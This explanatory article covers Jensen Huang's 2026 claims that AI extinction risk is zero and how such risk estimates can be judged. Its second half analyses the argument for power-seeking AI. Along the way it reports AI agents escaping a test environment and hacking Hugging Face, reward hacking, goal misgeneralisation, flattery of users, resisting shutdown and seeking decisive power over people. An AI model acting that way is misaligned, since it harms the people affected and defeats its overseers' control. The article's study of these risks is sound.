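# Jensen Huang's dismissal of AI extinction risk, and how to judge whether the risk is serious

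## What Huang said and whom he was answering

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's advanced AI. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company and supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives have both publicly warned about the dangers of AI. In 2026 Huang became the best-known opponent of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In July he called the idea "complete nonsense", and in September he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%.

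Companies are building AI systems that can do more and more with less and less supervision. If those systems outperformed people at most things and pursued aims nobody intended, people might be unable to stop them. Those who take this risk seriously, whom their opponents call "doomers", disagree about how likely it is, how soon it could come, and whether it would kill everyone or leave people alive but powerless.

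### Terms

Press coverage uses "doom", "takeover" and "the end of the world" almost interchangeably, although the words cover several different outcomes:

- Extinction is the death of every human being.
- An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.
- Disempowerment is a state in which people survive but can no longer decide what happens to them.
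- Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can readily regain it.
- P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give one without a date or a definition.

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Much of the dispute concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a computer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, by means they would accept. Containment means keeping a system in an isolated environment so that it cannot affect anything outside it. Verification, a term Huang takes from chip design, means checking that a product meets its specification before release.

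A superforecaster is someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The warnings

Most of the people Huang was answering run AI companies, work for them, or did the research that made them possible. One of these researchers is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20%. He also told CNN in August 2026 that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because there is too little evidence to calculate a precise probability (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*).

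The argument became front-page news in September. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*, describes this as slowing the rate at which models' capabilities improve. Amodei wanted time to put safety precautions in place, and proposed independent evaluators, common safety standards and international cooperation.

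Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed the essay within hours, and Elon Musk also agreed with it. Altman had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. By 2 September, at a meeting of G20 ministers where Huang also spoke, Altman was telling governments that they had to use AI and that "worry is warranted". Later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their warnings about the risks to humanity to the United Nations.

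### Huang's statements, in order

Huang held a milder version of his view before 2026. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" and argued that AI was getting safer as it got more powerful (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*). On another podcast, No Priors, he complained that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with what he called a science fiction narrative, a remark later quoted by TechRadar. Around the start of May 2026, he still said that the people giving the warnings were trying to be helpful, but that their predictions would backfire (Ma, 2026).

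In July Huang gave an hour-long interview to the news site Axios at the opening of a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that makes AI equipment for Nvidia. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* quotes him calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense", the phrase that made the headlines. He used the same two words about the forecast that AI will destroy half of American jobs. He asked Washington not to let "science fiction" influence policy, to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and not to restrict AI because of scenarios that have not happened.

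Huang spoke at the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September, mostly about adopting AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks* reports that he compared AI to roads, electricity and the internet. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO urges G20 to avoid AI rules on theoretical harms* quotes him as saying the greatest danger is "that you are left behind". He also told governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, reports that he compared AI to the car, which became safer as the technology advanced.

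Twelve days later, President Donald Trump phoned Huang during Huang's onstage interview at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference that grew out of an investors' podcast. Huang put the call on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and then, "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that opposition to AI suited people who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Trump also posted on his social network that month that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX".

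Reports differ over how far Huang went along with this. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, says that he agreed with the president and credited him with seeing through the complexities of the issue. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he did not adopt the word "hoax". These accounts are compatible, since the press quotes Huang siding with Trump in general terms but does not quote him calling the fears a hoax. At the event, he said that predictions of AI ending the world were "not grounded in science" and that fear had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety.

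The sources also disagree about the date of the All-In remarks. Dina's headline wrongly puts them in August, and the article, published on 19 September, treats them as weeks old. Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, reported the call on the day it happened, Monday 14 September. Bloomberg gave the same date, and Stanciuc's account came out the next morning. The date matters a little because Dina argues that Huang's position hardened between All-In and his next big interview, which were only four days apart.

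In between, Huang attended a meeting on AI with King Charles. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Regulate the products* on 17 September that Huang had said there that AI should not be regulated like social media, and that lawmakers should regulate products instead.

Huang's next big interview was with CBS. CBS News first reported it in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* on Friday 18 September, and the full interview followed on Sunday. In it Huang said there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, also reports that he called the warnings "irresponsible". It made no sense to Huang that the people building AI were the ones frightening the public about it, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Dina, working from the Friday excerpt, read the interview as a call to go as fast as possible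 regardless of anyone else. Hong's later account includes the qualification "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should".

The New York Times published Huang's longest statement of his case on 23 September, in an interview that its columnist Ezra Klein had recorded at Nvidia's headquarters. Much of the interview was about an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang said the testers had failed at containment, because they had not isolated the agents properly, and at alignment, by which he meant setting limits on the methods a program may use to pursue its goal (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). His advice to a lab in that position was "Don't ship the product". When Klein raised Hinton's estimate, Huang answered, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He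 called fears of an existential threat a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

### Seven claims

Across these interviews Huang makes at least seven claims. They need separate treatment, since a person could accept some and reject others without contradiction.

1. The chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is zero. This is the only one of the seven with a number and a date, and it is stronger than the "extremely unlikely" of December 2025.

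2. The warnings are not grounded in science. This is a claim about evidence. Huang told Klein that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research, and asked for a debate that was "evidence based".

3. The forecasters' record is bad. "Their track record is literally horrible," he said of the doomers. His example was Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which Huang counts as a prediction that failed.

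4. Safety is an engineering problem. A Chinese report of the Klein interview, by 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, gives the reasoning most fully. For Huang, AI is software with an objective and has no will of its own, so engineers can deal with the danger by technical means such as isolating systems while they test them. He holds up his own industry as the model. Nvidia, he says, spends about 80% of its effort on verification and 20% on design, whereas most labs spend 80% on capability.

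5. Existing law suffices, and any rules should address actual harm. Companies that ship unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability, he told Klein. To CBS he said that companies should answer under current law before legislators rush to write new rules for AI.

6. The people warning have ulterior motives. Huang has suggested more than one. In July he said that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". At a Goldman Sachs conference in the week before All-In he suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". To CBS he said that the labs wanted relief from laws that already bind them. In the same interview he also said that he did not know what their motives were.

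7. The warnings themselves do harm. Huang told Klein that they could scare young people out of going to college, for fear that AI would leave them without job prospects. He had told Axios that frightening workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than the ones the warnings describe, and that an overreaction could slow adoption and cost America its competitive edge.

The fifth and sixth claims depend on each other. Amodei and Altman argue in part that companies should slow down together, but competition law can prevent agreements between rivals. Huang told Klein that this was the first time he had known chief executives to want exemptions from competition and product liability law as a condition of slowing down. He takes the request as a sign of their real motives. According to 董, Huang says he does not oppose regulation as such, but objects to companies trying to escape liability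 for a technology by pleading that they cannot control it.

### What he concedes

Huang does not say that AI is already safe. He has called safety "paramount" and told CBS that concerns about it are legitimate. Five days after the Klein interview, Nvidia released a platform for containing and monitoring AI agents. Huang said in an accompanying statement that society would see the full benefit of AI only "if we solve AI safety".

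Some of his concessions go further than the headlines suggest. At All-In he advised any company that felt it was "out of control" to slow or pause its work, which, as Dina observed, is close to the proposals for a slowdown. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. Talking to Klein, he welcomed third-party safety auditors. He also expected the labs' division of effort between capability and safety to flip, and thought the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold. He said that if labs say there is no way to contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

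Huang and Klein disagreed about whether a lab would stop voluntarily. Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees said that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Huang rejected the premise, saying that nobody is pushing the labs to ship products they have not tested.

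## Restating the claim so that it can be checked

Huang's 0% and Hinton's 10 to 20% can't be compared directly. Huang's figure is for the end of the world by 2030, while the press has attached Hinton's to several different events and time spans. A probability of doom means little unless the person giving it says what would count as doom, by when, and under what conditions.

### The event

The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by severity. It defines a risk as catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population over a wide area but allows eventual recovery. An existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. That covers extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

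"Affected" is a much weaker condition than "killed". Killing a tenth of humanity today would mean more than 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918, one of Grey and Segerie's historical examples of a catastrophe, killed 50 to 100 million people, at most about 6% of those then alive. A forecaster who counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity would leave it out.

Extinction would be both an existential catastrophe and the death of more than a tenth of humanity, so it cannot be more probable than either. Permanent disempowerment could happen without anyone dying, so a person can consistently think it fairly likely and extinction very unlikely.

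"Societal collapse", which Klein asked Huang about, is the vaguest term. It could mean that governments and supply chains fail for ten years and the survivors then rebuild. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that a collapse could be irrecoverable, but that the probability of this is extremely low. On that view, most collapses would not be existential catastrophes.

Huang has not defined "the end of the world" either. The natural reading is extinction. If he also means that AI will not take power from people who go on living, his claim is much broader. In December 2025, he called a takeover "extremely unlikely", but that was a different event and he gave no deadline. His move from "extremely unlikely" to 0% may make him seem more certain partly because the question changed.

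Anyone giving an estimate should also say which causes it includes. Grey and Segerie separate misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI, from misalignment, where the system pursues something its developers did not intend. They add systemic risks, which arise from how society adopts AI without any single actor intending them. Huang's argument that software has no will of its own is about misalignment, and it does not rule out misuse, such as people designing a pandemic with AI's help.

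### Hinton's changing question

In July 2025 Hinton estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported his estimate as a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within 30 years. In another interview, which Fortune also covered, he gave the same range for AI systems taking over, without giving a time frame. He said nearly all experts could agree only that the probability was very likely between 1% and 99%.

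On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about Coxon's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. 箫雨 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*, reports that Hinton thought 10% was reasonable and 1% would be silly, though he said nobody knew how to estimate the figure. Six weeks later the headline of an El País interview quoted him as saying, "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us" (Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*). The headline gives no time frame and does not define "destroy". He may have changed his mind or been answering a different question.

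The time span has also shortened. Hinton told Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and that he now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. If he kept his estimate at 10% as the period shrank from 30 years to ten, the implied risk per year would have tripled, from about 0.35% to about 1%.

Hinton replied to Huang in a Guardian interview that he had not been predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He compared the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. But everyone knows what a bus crash is and when the journey ends. An estimate with no fixed event or date can never turn out wrong, and Huang is right that such a number is not a scientific result.

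The two men are answering different questions, however. Hinton could believe there is a 10% chance of extinction over 30 years and put almost none of it before 2031. Coxon's warning is the closest to the one Huang rejected. As 箫雨 reports, Coxon wrote that the people developing AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That warning has an event and a date but no probability, and Coxon's own figure of more than 10% was for ten years. When a line under the headline of The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) repeats that estimate, it keeps the ten years but leaves out the percentage.

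### From one date to another

Estimates for different dates can be compared by converting each one to a yearly risk. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is *h*, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A 5% risk between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100, spread evenly over those 74 years, gives an *h* of about 0.07% a year. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the risk is about 0.3%.

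The same method works for other estimates:

| Total risk | Period, from the end of 2026 | Risk by the end of 2030, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74 years | 0.3% |
| 10% | 30 years | 1.4% |
| 20% | 30 years | 2.9% |
| 10% | 10 years | 4.1% |

The first row rounds to 0%, so someone could say "0% by 2030" and still believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending the world this century.

An even spread is a poor assumption if the danger comes from AI much more capable than today's. In that case the risk is concentrated in the years when such AI arrives, and the estimate has two parts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030, and a 5% chance that catastrophe follows soon after it arrives. Multiplying them gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by about 2030. (The true figure would be slightly lower, since if the AI arrived in December 2030 the catastrophe would probably come after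 the deadline.)

Suppose very capable AI is certain to arrive before 2100, and the 5% risk applies whenever it does. The risk for the century is still about 5%, but the risk by 2030 depends on how likely such AI is to arrive by then. A 20% chance of arrival by 2030 gives a risk of 1%, more than three times the figure from the even spread, while a 2% chance gives 0.1%. Two people who agree about how dangerous such AI would be can therefore differ tenfold about the risk by 2030 because they disagree about when it will arrive.

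The 5% in this example is conditional on very capable AI arriving. A reader who takes it for the overall chance of catastrophe by 2030 will overstate the risk fivefold. Warnings are also often conditional on policy. Some describe what will happen if companies carry on as they are. If governments then step in and nothing terrible happens, that doesn't show the warning was wrong.

### Why a literal zero is a mistake

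Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability using evidence. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 0.1%, for example, is odds of 1 to 999. The updated odds are the original odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose someone starts with a 0.1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030, and then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 29%, and a third to about 89%. Someone who starts at zero would stay there after any escape, attack or accident, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

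The statistician Dennis Lindley called the remedy Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical truths and falsehoods. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese deserved perhaps one chance in a million, because someone who gave it a probability of 0 would not change their mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

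A probability of one in a million satisfies Cromwell's rule, which doesn't determine how large the probability should be or how strong any piece of evidence is. People who think the Hugging Face break-in was equally likely whether or not AI threatens humanity should give it a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave their estimate unchanged.

Scoring rules, which grade forecasts against what happened, lead to a similar conclusion. A rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a logarithmic one in his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*. Written as a penalty, the score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens, the penalty is 2.3 for a forecast of 10%, 4.6 for 1%, and 6.9 for 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

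Some proper rules are less severe. The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, so a 0% forecast for an event that then happens receives a penalty of only 1 point, barely more than a 0.1% forecast would. The logarithmic rule fits Huang's wording better, because a literal 0% forecast expresses complete certainty.

Neither rule could ever settle the question of extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. If humanity is still here in January 2031, Huang's 0% forecast will get a perfect score, but a 1% forecast will get a penalty of only 0.01 under the logarithmic rule. Survival until then would be almost no evidence that Huang was right and the 1% forecaster was wrong.

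### Zero as "too small to matter"

Huang was speaking on television, and people often say "zero" when they mean a risk is too small to bother with. Reading him this way is fairer and avoids the problem with Bayes' rule, but the claim that the risk is that small still needs support. Dina notes that the labs themselves publish capability thresholds and risk estimates instead of using zero.

Suppose "too small to matter" means a chance of catastrophe below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) by the end of 2030. If the chance of catastrophe once very capable AI arrives is 5%, Huang would have to show that the chance of such AI arriving by the end of 2030 is below 0.2%. If the chance of arrival is 20%, he would have to show that the chance of catastrophe afterwards is below 0.05%.

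Huang argues mainly for the second, because he rests his case on engineering and not on very capable AI being far off. To turn that argument into a number, he would need evidence of how often containment fails and how often a failure could grow into something nobody can stop. He accepts that containment failed in the Hugging Face incident, so his case depends on the rate of unstoppable failures being extremely low and staying low as systems become more capable.

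About 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe cannot, on their own, show that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000. If something has not happened in *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, gives the chance of it happening next year as 1/(*n* + 2). For 70 years, that is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. This is not a reliable estimate of the risk, because the rule treats every year as a repeat of the same trial, and the programs of the 1960s could not have killed everyone.

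Huang's complaint that the warnings are "not grounded in science" does not justify putting the risk at zero either. If there is too little evidence to support an estimate of 10%, it is also hard to support one of 0.01%. Huang could fairly start from a low estimate because so many predictions of the end of the world have failed, but he would then have to revise it in response to evidence.

### Confident predictions of doom

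People who are nearly sure of catastrophe should give the same details. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book about superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives an event and a condition but no date, so it conflicts with Huang's claim about 2030 only if someone builds such a system by then.

The two-part calculation also limits these predictions. Anyone who gives very capable AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 cannot give it more than a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, however deadly they think it would be. If they are 95% sure that it would kill everyone soon after arriving, their figure for 2030 is 19%. To reach 95%, they would have to be at least 95% sure that it will arrive in time and at least 95% sure that it will then be fatal, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

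Cromwell's rule applies at this end of the scale too, because a person who is 100% certain of doom would never become more hopeful, however many safety methods succeeded. A forecast that stops short of certainty can still score badly. If humanity survives 2030, someone who gave extinction by then a 95% chance will have a logarithmic penalty of 3.0, about 300 times that of someone who said 1%.

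## Examining the argument that AI could end humanity

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Estimates depend on an argument about what very capable AI agents would do:

1. Companies build AI agents that can plan ahead and that outperform people at work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or business strategy.
2. Companies and governments have strong reasons to use these agents.
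3. Training leaves some of the agents with goals that nobody intended.
4. Those agents gather resources and avoid shutdown, because this helps with almost any goal.
5. They become powerful enough to overrule people.
6. People fail to correct the problem in time.

A goal here is an outcome that a system steers towards in many different situations, whether or not it feels or wants anything. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* calls a close variant of this argument "suggestive but not watertight". Huang does not dispute that companies will build and use such agents, since Nvidia sells the chips they run on, but he disagrees that people could lose control of them.

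### Building the agents and using them

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring power, they make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to recognise what power over people would let them do. An agent organising a conference for a company would have all three if it negotiated better than any human, planned the event over several months, and could work out that access to the company's bank account would make its task easier.

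Companies can have an incentive to build dangerous agents even if everyone would prefer safe ones. Carlsmith compares this to furniture. If people buy tables, and manufacturers can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make flammable tables. Competition adds to the pressure. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a firm that wants to keep people in charge of its decisions may have to give this up when its rivals let AI decide faster and more cheaply.

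Carlsmith allows that companies might find they don't need agents of this kind because collections of specialised systems do the same work.

### How training can produce the wrong goals

Developers build a modern AI system by running a process that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure, such as correct answers or approval from human raters. They do not write its behaviour line by line. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, describes AI systems as "grown rather than crafted" in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). His example is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. He says OpenAI could not go into the system and remove the flattery, and that instructing it to stop largely failed.

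The score used to train an AI system may measure the wrong thing. Carlsmith describes a system that developers trained on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head.

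Training with a good score can still produce the wrong goal if two goals lead to the same behaviour during training. Thorstad's example is an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Soares compares this to human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to healthy food, but it now leads them to Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for having children.

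Soares concludes that the helpfulness of today's AI is no evidence of whether its goals are good, because a system with strange goals that happen to overlap with good ones would also behave well in training. This conclusion is too strong, since a system with the wrong goals would probably slip up somewhere. Good behaviour in a very wide range of situations is therefore at least modest evidence of good goals, though the evidence is weaker if the system can tell when people are testing it.

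Thorstad doubts that training mistakes will be bad enough to matter. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives so little weight to avoiding human disempowerment that it would accept that outcome for the sake of something else. He thinks language models are much less likely to make such errors than simple game-playing agents, because they have learned from text about almost everything. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

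Carlsmith had already answered part of this. He expects advanced AI to understand what people want, and thinks the difficulty is getting it to act accordingly. Soares gives the example of chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions in real conversations, even though they answer sensibly, when asked how to treat a user who shows signs of psychosis, that the user should get some sleep. A model's description of what it would do is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Thorstad is still right that keys, tomatoes and flattery are a long way from accepting the disempowerment of humanity.

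### Why many goals favour gaining power

The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists five such steps: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

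OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. Carlsmith reports that the hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them.

An AI system can behave in unintended ways without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during storms. This could do serious harm, but it would not threaten humanity. The danger would be much greater if the system also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted its operators' attempts to take it off the grid.

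Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically in 2021 that most goals favour power. Their definition of an agent's power in a situation *s* is:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Put simply, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goal it might have.

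Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options tend to give more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, staying on has a 90% chance of being better for that goal.

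Thorstad objects that this depends on how one counts. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The same theorem then implies that most goals favour entering this "Dreamland" and never leaving. In the example above, dividing "off" into 100 variations would make one of them the top-ranked outcome about 92% of the time. This would be an easy way to make AI safe if it worked. But if it would fail because a sophisticated agent would treat all the variations as the same thing, then counting options is a poor guide to what real agents would do.

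He also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will seek some power, and that many agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends instrumental convergence, makes a similar concession in response to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

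Carlsmith replies that human restraint depends on circumstances. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The easier it is to gain power, the more agents will seek it. This is plausible, but picking up the cheque harms nobody. Thorstad's bank robber example shows that some obstacles are moral, and the argument still needs a reason to think an AI system would ignore them.

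*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for signs of instrumental convergence as training progressed. A small open model answered 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown and copying itself, and another AI model judged whether the answers showed power-seeking reasoning. The judge found such reasoning in 25% of answers after the model had learned from example answers, and in 38% after training on which answers people prefer. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions to problems, the share peaked at 46% and ended at 12%. The rise from 38% to 46% amounts to six answers and could be chance. The later fall is clearer, although a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average. Training for rewards evidently doesn't always increase power-seeking reasoning, but the test covered only a small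 model's written answers.

### Can high intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, even a trivial one like making paperclips. It contradicts the common reply that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to wipe out humanity. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. On that view, a more intelligent system would get better at making paperclips without ever concluding that they were pointless. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. More intelligence would make it better at losing, but would not persuade it that winning, or ending poverty, was the right thing to do.

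The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that this argument treats intelligence as mere skill at achieving given goals, whereas general intelligence would include the ability to reflect on goals and reject them. But an agent needs some standard to judge its goals by, and that standard might come from its other goals.

A sufficiently intelligent AI might discover objective moral truths and act on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) points out that this hope requires three philosophical positions all to be true. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (he calls this cognitivism), and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them (internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three are true, the correct morality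 would also have to favour keeping humanity alive and in control.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, in which intelligence and goals can combine freely in any environment, from a weak form, in which each combination is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples count only against the strong form.

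The weak form shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not that bad goals are likely, because intelligence and good goals might usually go together in the systems that companies train. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely has to show that training tends to produce bad goals.

### Gaining decisive power

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admitted he had earlier left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An agent can have some reason to seek power and stronger reasons not to. He compares such an agent to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live in hiding. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

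Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values her present life at 50 points, a successful theft at 80 (allowing for guilt) and a failed one at −100. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10 points, so she does better by staying honest. Stealing is better only if her chance of success is above 83%.

Early writers on AI risk often assumed that a superintelligent system would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Such a system would almost certainly succeed if it tried to take control, and it would have so many ways to do so that its scruples about any one of them would hardly matter. Even a slight preference for being in control could then be enough to make it try. If a system lacks this advantage, people can discourage it from seeking power by making failure likely, as well as by improving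 its goals. This supports Huang's emphasis on containment, at least for systems that people can still contain.

AI could gain an advantage partly because software is easy to copy. Growiec and Prettner note that a company with enough hardware can run many copies of its best system, while nobody can copy a brilliant scientist. They expect small leads to grow as AI improves itself, until one system may dominate the others. Instrumental convergence alone does not support this forecast, which is about how fast AI will progress and how widely it will spread.

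### Failing to correct it in time

Carlsmith thinks people might stop a power-seeking AI. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and he expects people to respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Similarly, accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power.

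These corrections could come too late if AI research becomes largely automated and capabilities rise very quickly. They could also fail if safe methods are expensive, because careful companies would fall behind careless ones. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until it was powerful enough to stop cooperating. Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, since nobody could repair a system that had already taken control. Their argument applies only to that final failure, though, and people could still learn from earlier ones.

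### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true by 2070:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and said he might add a percentage point or two for related scenarios that do not fit every premise.

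Others have put their own numbers into the same framework. The forecaster Eli Lifland reached 30% in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and about 4% afterward. The last column of the table shows what Carlsmith's total would be if he were certain of one premise and left the others unchanged.

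| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Carlsmith's total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 6.4% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 12.8% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 7.9% |
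| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | 40% | 80% | 12.8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 5.4% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **30%** | |

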